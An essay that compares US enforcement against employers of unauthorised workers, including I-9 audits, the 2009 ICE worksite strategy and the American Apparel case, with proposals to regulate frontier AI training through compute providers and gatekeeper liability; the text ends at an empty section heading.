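# Policing employers of unauthorised workers as a precedent for policing AI compute providers

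## Hiring law, AI computing and the comparison between them

Since 1986 the United States has enforced its ban on unauthorised work mainly against employers. A firm that knowingly hires someone without legal permission to work in the country (an unauthorised worker) risks fines and, in serious cases, criminal charges. These penalties are called employer sanctions. The worker commits no federal crime simply by taking the job. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence have a similar design, with which immigration enforcement has forty years of experience. They would enforce rules on training the most powerful AI models through the companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing power.

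### The 1986 Act and Form I-9

Congress passed the Immigration Reform and Control Act in October 1986, and President Reagan signed it on 6 November. The Act was a compromise that offered legal status to most unauthorised immigrants who had arrived before 1982, and to some farm workers, and made employers answerable for whom they hired. About 2.7 million people eventually gained permanent residence through it. Until then, federal law had mostly left employers alone. California passed its own law fining employers of unauthorised workers in 1971, when the federal government had only "a peripheral concern" with the matter, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) later put it in *Arizona v. United States*.

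The employer provisions are now in section 1324a of Title 8 (*Aliens and Nationality*) of the U.S. Code. They forbid a firm to hire, or to recruit or refer for a fee, a person it knows has no permission to work. They also forbid a firm to keep employing someone after learning that they have no permission to work, or to knowingly obtain such a person's labour through a contractor. Separately, a firm breaks the law if it hires anyone, even a citizen, without checking their papers.

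Permission to work depends on a person's status at a particular time. Permanent residents have it, and so do other foreigners whom the law or the government has authorised to do the job. An employee who is authorised in February can be unauthorised in April if their permit expires in March.

The Act puts the hiring offence on the firm, but workers can still face consequences that may well be worse than a fine. They can lose the chance of permanent residence, the government can remove them from the country, and using false papers to get the job is a crime. Congress debated criminal penalties for workers who look for or do unauthorised work and deliberately rejected them. A commission it had set up called such penalties "unnecessary and unworkable". When Arizona tried to make the same conduct a state crime, the U.S. Supreme Court struck the provision down because Congress had rejected those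 penalties.

Employers record the required check on Form I-9. The new employee states on the form, under penalty of perjury, that they are a citizen or national, a permanent resident or otherwise authorised to work. The employer then examines documents. A US passport proves both identity and permission to work; an employee without one can show, for example, a driver's licence and a Social Security card. The employer also signs under penalty of perjury. The documents need only reasonably appear genuine on their face, and an employer that accepts such documents need not ask for others. The employer keeps the form for three years after hiring or one year after the job ends, whichever is later, and the government sees it only if an inspector asks.

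An I-9 audit begins when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) serves an employer with a Notice of Inspection, according to the agency's fact sheet, *Form I-9 Inspection*. The employer gets at least three business days to hand over its forms. ICE usually also requests the payroll and a list of current and former employees, which lets auditors spot paid workers for whom the firm has no form. The employer gets at least ten business days to correct minor errors such as a missing address. If a worker's papers seem to belong to someone else, or are otherwise invalid, ICE sends a Notice of Suspect Documents. The worker can then try to prove permission to work, and an employer that keeps unauthorised people on after the notice risks penalties. An audit may end in a finding of compliance, a warning or a fine. The clothing maker American Apparel lost about 1,500 workers in 2009 because of one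 such audit.

### Chips, FLOP and training runs

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. It comes from AI chips, processors that perform very many simple calculations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The chips sit in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling.

Training gives a model its abilities. A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers. The developer's software gives the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats this a huge number of times. Each arithmetic operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total is the usual measure of a training run's size. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the limit of current abilities.

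AI policy repeatedly uses 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the government of training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as having emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny.

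Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the order came out, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon's cloud business announced at around that time, would need 58 days at full speed. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, and at 40 per cent of full speed the job would take nearly five months. To reduce this waiting, developers generally want the chips close together on a very fast network rather than scattered across ordinary offices.

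Developers pay for all this compute because using more of it has produced better AI systems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, and that performance on the basic training task improves smoothly as compute grows.

More recent evidence complicates the link between compute and ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A day later, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute. Another user replied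 that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan had said only "most".

That reply is fair, but a threshold that misses most of a leading developer's models already has a problem. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP still requires industrial quantities of chips, since it would occupy a thousand H100s for 116 days at full speed, but a thousand chips are much easier to obtain than twenty thousand.

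AI chips are also used mainly for inference, the computing a trained model does to produce each answer, rather than for training. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. Anyone looking for training runs in a data centre would therefore have to find them among a larger amount of inference.

### The supply chain

The chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. It works from other companies' designs, chiefly Nvidia's but also Google's and Amazon's. Server builders such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then mount the chips in racks with memory and networking.

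Compute providers install the racks in data centres and give customers access over the internet, usually as a cloud service. The three largest outside China are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are at the end of the supply chain.

Companies often work at more than one stage. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models on them. Meta owns much of the compute it uses. Most other large developers rent, often under a long partnership with one of the big cloud companies. A scheme that relies on providers to check their customers would not cover a developer using its own data centre, because that developer has no provider. Hiring law has a similar gap because self-employed people do not fill in an I-9 for their own work.

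### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better target for regulation than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their physical size. They have drawn up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Satellites can pick out most data centres, though an owner might hide one underground. But satellites cannot show which computation is running inside, or for whom. A regulator needs the owner's records for that, which is the main reason to involve compute providers.

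Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. But anyone can copy an algorithm once a researcher has published it, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no good unit for an engineer's talent.

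The supply of AI chips is concentrated because several stages of production each depend on a few companies, and newcomers cannot catch up quickly. ASML's chipmaking machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Jobs do worse on the same test. An employer can exclude a worker, and a payroll can be as exact as a chip count. But a landscaper who pays a crew in cash is hard to detect, and there are millions of employers. If enforcement through intermediaries works at all, compute should be one of the easier cases.

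*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that compute governance "simply is not suitable" for a broad domestic system of AI rules. It objects in particular to monitoring built into chips, which it says would be a government-mandated security hole and perhaps a back door for surveillance. That objection has force against devices inside chips, but less against an inspector reading a cloud company's customer files, which is the arrangement that resembles an I-9 audit.

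### The comparison

The two cases line up as follows.

| Hiring law | AI computing |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised worker | Training run that breaks the rules, or the developer behind it |
| Employer | Compute provider |
| Form I-9 | File from a know-your-customer check |
| Payroll record | Record of compute usage |
| I-9 audit | Inspection of the provider's records |

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a firm to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Banks already follow them to combat money laundering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would extend them to large cloud providers, which would log each customer's use under a verified identity and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the identity records and usage logs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses letting providers turn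 away unlicensed developers, and concedes that such methods depend on the providers' cooperation. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites earlier work that casts providers as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. The 1986 Act gives personnel departments roughly the last three of these roles.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a usage record in which AI companies log every workload with the chip type, the user, the kind of work and the GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). One of their sample entries is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours, or a thousand chips running for four days. A payroll similarly records who worked and for how long.

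Hiring and AI computing differ in ways that weaken the comparison. An employer can usually check a government document to see whether a worker has permission to work. No US agency issues permits to train frontier models, so a compute provider currently has no equivalent document to check. Hiring also happens on a definite day, while a training run accumulates computation over weeks and may cross a threshold only near the end. American firms make tens of millions of hires a year, whereas *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated in 2025 that only a few companies could train frontier models, each once or twice a year.

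The comparison is an argument by analogy, and each part needs to be tested separately. It covers whom the state holds responsible in enforcement, what that party must record and who inspects the records. It does not liken migrants to AI systems. Unlike a training run, which is a computation that a company has paid for, unauthorised workers are people who can lose their livelihoods when the law is enforced.

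A designer of a compute scheme would have to settle these questions, and the employer record has something to offer on each:

- Which firms in the chain should the law make responsible, and should the developer answer for the same breach?
- What must a provider do, and how much must it know about a customer's plans before it becomes liable?
- How can a provider tell who is really renting its chips, if a customer can hide behind a shell company much as a worker can borrow someone else's Social Security number?
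- Can usage records reveal a large training run without the provider reading its customer's code?
- How big must a fine be for a giant cloud company to care, and will inspectors still be turning up five years later?
- If the checks do work, where will the forbidden activity go?

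## From workplace raids to payroll audits and the American Apparel case

ICE began its audit of American Apparel under President George W. Bush, nearly sixteen months before the Obama administration adopted a 2009 policy that moved enforcement away from raids on workers and towards audits of employers. Even so, the audit usually appears in accounts of that policy.

### The Bellingham raid and the April strategy

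Under Bush, ICE was best known for raids. Agents arrived at a workplace without warning and arrested the workers, as at six Swift meatpacking plants in 2006 and a slaughterhouse in Postville, Iowa, in 2008. Immigration officials had already used audits before Bush took office. In 1998, in Operation Vanguard, they checked the names of 24,310 workers at 40 Nebraska meatpacking plants. They wrote to 4,762 people about bad documents, and more than 3,500 lost their jobs, according to the labour journalist David Bacon in ZNetwork.

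On 24 February 2009, five weeks into Obama's presidency, ICE agents arrested 28 workers at Yamato Engine Specialists, an engine manufacturer in Bellingham, Washington. ICE (2009) announced that it would put them in deportation proceedings. The agency's press secretary told The Washington Times (2009) that the case had started with information from two gang members ICE had arrested earlier.

Janet Napolitano, the new Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversaw ICE, told a congressional hearing the next day that nobody had told her about the raid. She ordered a review. JURIST's *US Secretary of Homeland Security calls for review of workplace immigration raid* (2009) quotes her view that enforcement should focus on employers who "intentionally and knowingly exploit the illegal labor market".

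The aftermath in Bellingham fit that description better than the raid had. ICE released many of the workers and gave them work permits, Fox News reported in *ICE releases workers arrested in Washington state raid*. In August two directors of the firm, a brother and sister, each pleaded guilty to a felony. They admitted knowing that workers had put false names and Social Security numbers on their I-9 forms, according to the Department of Justice's *Officers of Bellingham Engine Company Plead Guilty to Felony Immigration Violations* (2009). The workers had permission to stay only while the government prosecuted their employer. By December they were facing deportation again, Valdes (2009) reported in the Associated Press story *Washington raid brings deportations, mixed signals*. Valdes also described Bellingham as the administration's only workplace raid up to then.

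The new policy came out on 30 April. The Department of Homeland Security's *Worksite Enforcement Strategy* (2009), a fact sheet of about one page, made the criminal prosecution of employers who knowingly hire unauthorised workers ICE's top priority. Forman (2009), ICE's director of investigations, instructed the field offices in a longer memo, also called *Worksite Enforcement Strategy*. Before arresting workers at a site, an office would normally need an indictment, a warrant or a commitment from federal prosecutors to prosecute the employer. ICE's existing humanitarian guidelines would apply to any operation involving 25 or more unauthorised workers, down from 150.

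Audits had a supporting role in this plan. Forman called the I-9 audit the agency's most important administrative tool, useful for building a criminal case or, failing that, imposing a fine. Fines mattered less to her than prosecutions. She also told the offices that they would continue to arrest unauthorised workers they came across, so the memo did not shift enforcement entirely from workers to employers.

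Both documents base their case on one statistic. Of more than 6,000 arrests in worksite enforcement in 2008, only 135 (about 2 per cent) were of employers. The figure is accurate but a little unfair to the old policy. ICE's *Worksite Enforcement Overview* (2009) splits the total into more than 5,100 administrative arrests, for immigration violations, and more than 1,100 criminal arrests. A manager who is a US citizen cannot commit an immigration violation of that kind, so the criminal arrests are the better comparison, and employers made up about 12 per cent of those. "Employers" here includes supervisors and human resources staff as well as owners.

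By the 2013 fiscal year the share had risen to 40 per cent, when ICE reported 452 criminal arrests, 179 of them of people on the employer's side. But the number of such arrests had grown by only a third in five years. Most of the rise in the share came from a drop in criminal arrests of workers, from nearly a thousand to 273.

ICE expanded its audits of employers in 2009. *L.A. employers face immigration audits*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that on 1 July ICE notified 652 businesses (later given by ICE as 654) that it would inspect their hiring records, more than in the entire previous fiscal year. On 19 November ICE (2009) announced another 1,000 audits.

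### Whether the audits fell on large employers

One possible explanation for this shift is cost. On this account, small-scale, unreported work is expensive to find, so the authorities stopped looking for it and turned to large employers, which have payrolls to inspect and reputations to protect. If that were right, it would be a useful precedent for AI, where a few very large firms control access to compute.

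The documents of April 2009 do not support it. Forman mentioned the department's limited resources in one sentence, but as a reason to pursue employers as well as workers. She said nothing about preferring big firms to small ones. Her main argument was that the prospect of a job draws people into the country illegally, and that arresting a firm's workforce neither punishes nor deters the firm enough. The Department of Homeland Security gave much the same reasons. It wanted to reduce demand for unauthorised labour, protect jobs for people entitled to them and address the "root cause" of illegal immigration. ICE's overview, published the same day, states that no industry is exempt "regardless of size". It describes investigations that start with a lead, such as a tip from the public or a former employee, and gives priority to cases involving national security, public safety or serious exploitation.

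Official reasons are not always the real ones, but they can be checked against the firms ICE actually audited. ICE did not publish the names of the firms in the July batch, but its November release gives enough to work out an average. Agents had reviewed more than 85,000 I-9 forms from 654 businesses, or about 130 forms each. Since an audit normally covers former employees too, the typical current workforce was probably smaller than that. A firm with a hundred staff is not tiny, but American Apparel had 5,600 people in its Los Angeles manufacturing operations alone. The average could hide a few very large firms, but not many, given the total number of forms.

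ICE chose the July firms based on tips and leads. It chose the November firms based on leads, intelligence and their links to public safety and national security, for example through privately owned critical infrastructure. Size is not among the stated criteria for either batch.

There is also evidence that ICE found very large firms difficult to audit. In January 2011 it announced a new office for auditing employment records, the Employment Compliance Inspection Center. The agency's chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that the centre would meet a need to audit "even … the largest employers", according to Spak (2011), in *Feds to Put Screws to Employers of Illegals*. This suggests that ICE had not concentrated on the largest employers over the previous two years. Larger firms take longer to audit because there are more forms to read, so scarce resources may have kept ICE away from the biggest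 ones at first.

People probably still believe the cost story because the famous audits involved big workforces, while audits of very small firms do not make the news. In autumn 2009, about 1,200 janitors in Minneapolis lost their jobs after an audit of the cleaning company ABM. That was nearly as many people as ICE had arrested in all six Swift raids (MPR News, *1,200 janitors fired in 'quiet' immigration raid*, 2009).

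Part of the explanation holds up. An audit examines paperwork, so it can reach a firm that puts its workers on the books but will mostly miss one that pays them in cash, whatever the firm's size. An audit may also cost the government less per worker than a raid, which requires buses and agents, but neither Forman nor the department made that argument or gave any costs.

John Morton, who ran ICE, wanted "all manner of companies" to fear a visit and hoped to change the practices of American employers as a class, according to the Star-Bulletin's *Firing of immigrant workers divides Los Angeles* (2009). This was almost the opposite of picking a few big targets. ICE audited many firms, nearly all of them obscure, and counted on the audits to scare the rest. A regulator of compute providers would have only a few firms to oversee and could inspect them all. There may be a good case for relying on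 so few gatekeepers, but the 2009 strategy is not a precedent for it.

### How an audit proceeds

ICE's internal staff manual, *Guide to Administrative Form I-9 Inspections and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2008), shows how the agency carries out the audit procedure outlined earlier. It predates the April strategy by five months, which is another sign that the new policy adopted an existing system.

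With a Notice of Inspection, agents request I-9 forms, payroll, quarterly tax statements, the dates on which each employee started and left, and any letters in which the Social Security Administration told the employer that a worker's name and number did not match. Those letters can lead auditors to particular workers, and can later count against the employer as evidence of what it knew. An employer may waive its three days' notice, but an agent must not push for a waiver if the employer shows no interest.

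Once the forms arrive, auditors sort the mistakes into technical and substantive failures. Technical failures are minor, such as using the Spanish version of the form outside Puerto Rico. The employer has time to correct them, and an auditor returns within a week of the deadline to check. Substantive failures include a worker not ticking a box to declare their status, or an employer not signing the form or never filling one in. ICE can fine a firm for these without giving it time to correct them.

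ICE then compares the employer's records with government records. It blacked out its instructions for this step before releasing the guide, but the results suggest what the step involves. The Los Angeles Times reported that in many of the audits ICE had finished by July 2009, the Social Security numbers on file either did not exist or belonged to somebody else. An employer cannot tell this by looking at a convincing card. The employer could have used E-Verify, the federal online system that compares a new employee's details with government records, but in California that was voluntary. The audit therefore checks whether the firm did its job, but also uses information that the firm may never have had.

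ICE then sends the employer one of two letters about each worker it doubts. It sends a Notice of Suspect Documents if it has concluded that the worker is unauthorised, and a Notice of Discrepancies if it cannot tell. A Notice of Discrepancies usually points to a borrowed identity, and the worker can respond by meeting an agent at the workplace instead of sending in more documents. If the worker or the firm disputes a Notice of Suspect Documents, the firm may keep the worker on while ICE reviews the new evidence. If the documents do not settle the matter within 30 days, agents arrange an interview.

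Neither letter orders the firm to dismiss anyone, but the effect is much the same, because a firm that does nothing can be charged with knowingly continuing to employ the people named if they turn out to be unauthorised.

In the remaining steps, agents must deal with the unauthorised workers before they can act against the employer. They either arrest the workers or ensure what the guide calls "displacement from the workforce". They can then send the employer a correction notice, a warning or a Notice of Intent to Fine.

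ICE issues a warning to a firm with substantive failures if it expects the firm to comply in future. It does not issue one to a firm that knowingly hired unauthorised workers, backdated its forms or has had a warning before. If ICE proposes a fine, it must serve the notice in person, and the employer has 30 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If the employer does not ask for one, the fine becomes final and the employer cannot appeal. The employer can also negotiate a settlement with ICE's lawyers. Half of the July 2009 audits had ended by November with a finding of compliance or a warning.

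### American Apparel, 2008 to 2010

American Apparel made T-shirts and other casual clothes in a factory in downtown Los Angeles. It paid well above the usual rate for garment work, offered health benefits and advertised its clothes as sweatshop-free. Its chief executive, Dov Charney, was himself an immigrant and used the slogan "Legalize LA" to campaign for legal status for unauthorised immigrants.

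ICE inspected the company on 3 January 2008, according to a company press release reprinted in full in Shop-Eat-Surf-Outdoor's *American Apparel could lose 1,800 employees after immigration inspection* (2013). Bacon puts the start of the audit in 2007, but a listed company writing to its shareholders is the better source. The company's outside immigration lawyers reviewed its procedures in early 2008 and found it in "substantial compliance" with the law.

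The results took eighteen months. By 1 July 2009, ICE had told the company that, according to government databases, about 1,600 current employees did not appear to be authorised to work. ICE could not verify about 200 others because of discrepancies in their records. The two groups seem to correspond to the two kinds of letter in the guide.

ICE gave no indication that the company had knowingly hired any of them. Peter Schey, a lawyer for American Apparel, argued that any manufacturer or service business in an area with many immigrants would find the same thing in its files, because employers cannot see the government's records and have no reliable way to spot a forgery. Schey had an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to dismiss, because the law requires employers to accept papers that look genuine, and about a third of the company's sewing and dyeing workforce may have had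 such papers.

The workers had 30 to 60 days to produce better documents, according to ABC News' *1,600 American Apparel workers let go over legal status* (2009). Few did so. At the start of September Schey announced that about 1,500 people faced dismissal that month, as Chang (2009) reported in *American Apparel to dismiss 1,500 factory workers*. The company acted on its own after months of talks with ICE. Schey complained that the federal guidelines were "in a shambles". The Bush administration had proposed rules on what employers should do about mismatched records, but a court had blocked them and Obama's officials had decided to drop them.

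Press reports disagree about how many workers lost their jobs. ABC News reported 1,600 and the Star-Bulletin about 1,800, but those figures match the numbers of workers ICE had queried in July. The better figure is the company's own "over 1,500", given in March 2010 after the dismissals. It is unclear how many of the other 300 or so workers queried proved their right to work and how many had already left.

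The share of the workforce is just as muddled. Reports from the time range from 16 per cent to a third, mainly because they divide by different totals. The company's own figures give these percentages:

| | Of 5,600 manufacturing staff in the Los Angeles area | Of about 10,000 staff worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 workers queried in July | 32% | 18% |
| 1,500 workers dismissed in autumn | 27% | 15% |

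The Star-Bulletin's "more than a quarter of its workforce" is correct for the Los Angeles manufacturing staff, whether one counts the 1,800 or the 1,500, but not for the whole company. The manufacturing staff is the more useful total for judging the effect on production.

American Apparel probably paid no fine, though this is harder to establish. In July 2009 it was one of 80 companies that ICE planned to fine after earlier audits, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the amount could exceed $100,000. According to Schey, ICE had withdrawn the threat by the end of September. Bacon writes the same thing, but his source is also Schey. The section on legal proceedings in American Apparel's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2009, does not mention an ICE fine. That is only weak support, since a company with sales of $559 million might not list such a small sum, but nobody seems to have contradicted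 Schey.

The audit also hurt American Apparel's business. In July 2009 management had told investors that losing nearly all of the 1,800 workers would do no material harm, because the company had surplus stock, spare capacity and many job applications. It expected to replace only a fraction of the workers. In March 2010 it reported a substantial loss of manufacturing efficiency in the last quarter of 2009 and blamed this mainly on the "forced termination" of experienced workers. Its shares fell 14 per cent in after-hours trading, as Reuters reported in *American Apparel shares plunge 14 percent after layoffs* (2010). But the company had also just forecast a 10 per cent drop in sales at established shops and postponed its guidance for 2010, so the fall cannot be attributed to the audit alone.

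Net income dropped from $14.1 million in 2008 to $1.1 million in 2009. The audit did hurt the company, and management expected the damage to continue into 2010, but it was probably not the main reason for the drop. Gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods, rose from 54.0 to 57.3 per cent. (A one-off gift of shares to factory staff had depressed the 2008 figure, but the margin would have risen even without it.) The company was selling more through its own shops, where it earns more per shirt, and this outweighed the trouble in the factory. Profit fell because operating expenses rose by $37.1 million and interest by $8.7 million. In the third quarter of 2010 the company made an operating loss of $8 million, according to Apparel News' *American Apparel Reports Loss in Third Quarter* (2010). Sales were down by more than a tenth by then, which the loss of sewing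 staff does not obviously explain.

One of the dismissed seamstresses, whom Bacon calls Dolores Contreras, said her team of ten made 30 dozen T-shirts an hour, or 24 dozen each over an eight-hour day. She guessed that the replacements, mostly older women with papers, managed perhaps ten dozen. She had reason to be bitter and her numbers are rough, but like the company's statement to investors, they suggest that efficiency fell.

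Contreras had been taking home $400 for a four-day week. Two months after losing the job, she was working in a sweatshop for half as much and was three months behind on her electricity bill. In The Takeaway's *Immigrant workers axed by American Apparel*, another worker predicted the same outcome, with work in a sweatshop, cash under the table and no more taxes. A supervisor from Guatemala who had worked at the plant for nine years spent his last days there training new hires. ICE had arrested nobody at the factory by the end of September, though Morton would not rule out arrests. Charney wrote the workers a farewell letter and promised priority for future jobs to anyone who got their papers in order.

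### The complaint that audits punish workers

The law professor Bill Ong Hing told Bacon, "Sanctions pretend to punish employers. In reality, they punish workers." Javier Murillo, who led the janitors' union in Minneapolis, said ABM was promised that it would not be fined if it cooperated with the audit. Los Angeles's mayor, Antonio Villaraigosa, called the American Apparel dismissals devastating, and his office wanted the government to go after employers that exploit their staff. The head of the city's chamber of commerce asked for much the same thing, which suggests that the objection did not come only from the left.

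Others thought the policy let workers off too lightly. MPR News quoted a critic of the ABM audit who wanted the government to put the janitors into immigration proceedings and let each argue their case, because otherwise they were free to take another job. But Brian Bilbray, a Republican congressman from San Diego, was pleased, and saw American Apparel as typical of companies that had become "addicted to illegal labor".

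Hing is mostly right about the facts of this case. Some 1,500 workers lost good jobs, while the firm faced no charge and apparently no fine. This was to be expected, because under ICE's own guide agents remove the workers before they turn to the employer's penalty. But Hing's word "pretend" goes too far, since American Apparel did lose output and the directors at Bellingham got felony convictions.

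ICE defended its record on employers by pointing out in its overview that the presence of unauthorised workers does not prove the employer is responsible, and that building a case can take years. The defence is fair, since a firm that accepted plausible papers in good faith has done what the law requires, and fining it for the forgeries would be unjust. But it makes the problem more awkward, because the more honest the employer, the more completely the burden of an audit falls on the workers. The American Apparel audit, a showcase for the new approach, turned up no guilty employers, whereas the Bellingham raid that embarrassed Napolitano had turned up two.

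The government's main answer was that the case would deter other employers. Morton wanted a "truly national deterrent", and American Apparel's respectability helped because other respectable companies would notice. Officials also stressed that they no longer ended such investigations with a mass round-up, which made an enormous difference to workers with families. Morton argued in November that firms obeying the law deserved protection from rivals that gained an edge by breaking it. These arguments are coherent, but the deterrence argument only works if other employers then hired differently, and one well-publicised case cannot establish that. The applicants queuing outside the factory that September were almost all Spanish-speaking immigrants, like many of the people they hoped to replace.

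Much of the complaint is weaker when applied to AI. If a cloud company cut off a customer after a similar notice, the burden would fall first on a business suspected of breaking the rules, rather than on a garment worker who needs the wages. Most people designing such a scheme would want the suspected business to bear it.

Mistakes would still matter. In 2009 the food company Overhill Farms dismissed 254 workers over mismatched Social Security numbers after an audit by the tax authorities, and Bacon reports that some of the numbers were valid. A cloud company worried about penalties could be just as quick to cut off a legitimate developer. It could also be too slow to drop a large training customer, because that customer brings in a lot of money. American Apparel thought it could replace its workers from its pile of applications, and how quickly a provider acted might likewise depend on whether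 chips were scarce enough for it to have a waiting list of customers.

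## Choosing whom to police

Employer sanctions are a form of gatekeeper liability, which makes a third party legally responsible for stopping a violation by withholding something the violator needs. An employer can withhold a job, and a compute provider can withhold chips. The standard account of the idea, *Gatekeepers* by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), appeared in the same year that Congress passed the employer provisions. It mentions the proposals to penalise employers among examples of liability that turns a wrongdoer's associates into "de facto cops on the beat".

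### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman thought that a legislature should consider gatekeeper liability when four conditions hold. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the original wording, which comes to this:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
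4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties on workers had not deterred unauthorised work. Despite the risk of deportation, about 8 million unauthorised workers were in the US workforce in March 2010, according to a Pew estimate in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement’s Worksite Enforcement Administrative Inspection Process* (2014). Americans disagree about whether their work counts as serious misconduct. With AI, it is easier to argue that the misconduct is serious but harder to argue that penalties fail to deter it. A reckless frontier training run might do enormous harm, but a frontier developer is a company with offices and revenue, so the government can find it and fine it. A fine would not deter the developer if it could hide the run, or if a disaster would cost more than the company is worth.

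Neither employers nor compute providers have much reason to screen anyone unless the law makes them. A clothing factory gains from hiring a good seamstress whether or not she is authorised to work. A cloud company wants to know that its customers can pay, but it has no commercial reason to turn away a very large order, especially from a developer that is a long-standing partner.

Employers do not reliably stop unauthorised work, because a worker whom one firm turns away can keep trying others until a careless or dishonest one hires them. Dolores Contreras, the American Apparel seamstress, soon found other work. The United States had 5.7 million firms with employees in 2010, and ICE could inspect only a small percentage of them, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. Zittrain describes a similar weakness online. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the Supreme Court in 2005,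 but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because newer networks often had no central website or service for a court to shut down. A developer turned away by a compute provider has fewer alternatives, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and few companies have that many to spare.

The I-9 costs employers little because the check is shallow, as American Apparel found. Compute providers start with better information. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to measure how much compute a job has used. Providers could not use it to find out what data a developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test,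 because checking either currently requires access to the customer's code and data.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. At Overhill Farms, that harm fell on workers with valid Social Security numbers. In AI, it would fall on legitimate customers, who would have to tell a supplier more about their business than they would like and might lose service by mistake. A high threshold would limit the harm. Heim and colleagues would confine the duties to the few customers working at the frontier, which would spare a university department renting fifty chips.

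By this comparison, compute providers are more reliable gatekeepers than employers and probably less costly ones, and the two are about equal on private incentives. But the case for policing providers is weaker on Kraakman's first condition, that direct penalties can't adequately deter the wrongdoers. This condition comes first because a regulator that can deter developers directly may not need a gatekeeper at all.

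Kraakman also distinguished three gatekeeper roles, which Zittrain summarises. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some simple test. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. A chaperone uses a long, close relationship with a client to monitor and influence what the client does, as an accountant might. The 1986 Act makes the employer a bouncer, with no duty to report anyone. A compute provider could be a bouncer too, but whistleblowing may suit it better. A training run lasts for weeks, so a report can arrive while there is still time to act, and a provider that only reports does not have to judge whether its customer has broken the law.

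### Large firms and their insiders

A gatekeeper may also side with the wrongdoer. An employer and an unauthorised worker both gain if nobody asks questions, and so do a cloud company and a customer with a large budget. Economists have studied this problem in taxation, where employers report wages to the government and could in principle agree with their staff to under-report them.

In practice they mostly do not. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites a study by the US tax authorities which found that people evade tax on 56 per cent of income when third parties report little or nothing, and on less than 5 per cent when third-party reporting is substantial. Audits are rare and penalties low in both cases, so fear of audits and penalties does not explain the gap.

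Their explanation is that large firms cannot keep such secrets. A large firm needs accurate books to run its business, and many employees see them. Any of them can expose the fraud after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience, for a reward or by a slip in front of an inspector. Suppose, to simplify their model, that each informed employee has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fraud each year, independently of the others. With ten such employees, the fraud has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for the year. With a hundred, the chance is 37 per cent, and with five hundred it is less than 1 per cent. A government can therefore enforce the tax on large firms even with few audits and small fines. The theory fits the broad history, since in the 14 rich countries Kleven and colleagues examined, the growth in taxation over the twentieth century came entirely from taxes that rely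 on third-party information. They also cite research on Mexican payroll taxes finding that reporting by employers works better in larger firms.

The argument applies only to firms that knowingly employ unauthorised workers. It fits the engine manufacturer in Bellingham, whose directors knew about the false names, although that firm was not large and the tip came from outside. The argument does not apply to American Apparel, because ICE gave no sign that the company was colluding with anyone. Each worker with false papers had to conceal only their own. If there was no collusion, the company's thousands of workers had no shared secret to reveal.

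A large cloud company would find it hard to hide a customer's training run deliberately, because salespeople would know about the contract, engineers would have set up the network, and the accounts department would have sent very large bills. But the company could let only a few employees know that the run broke the rules. If the customer had lied about who it was or what it was doing, nobody at the company would know, so the provider's size, though a good protection against its own dishonesty, would hardly help.

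### Who owns the chips

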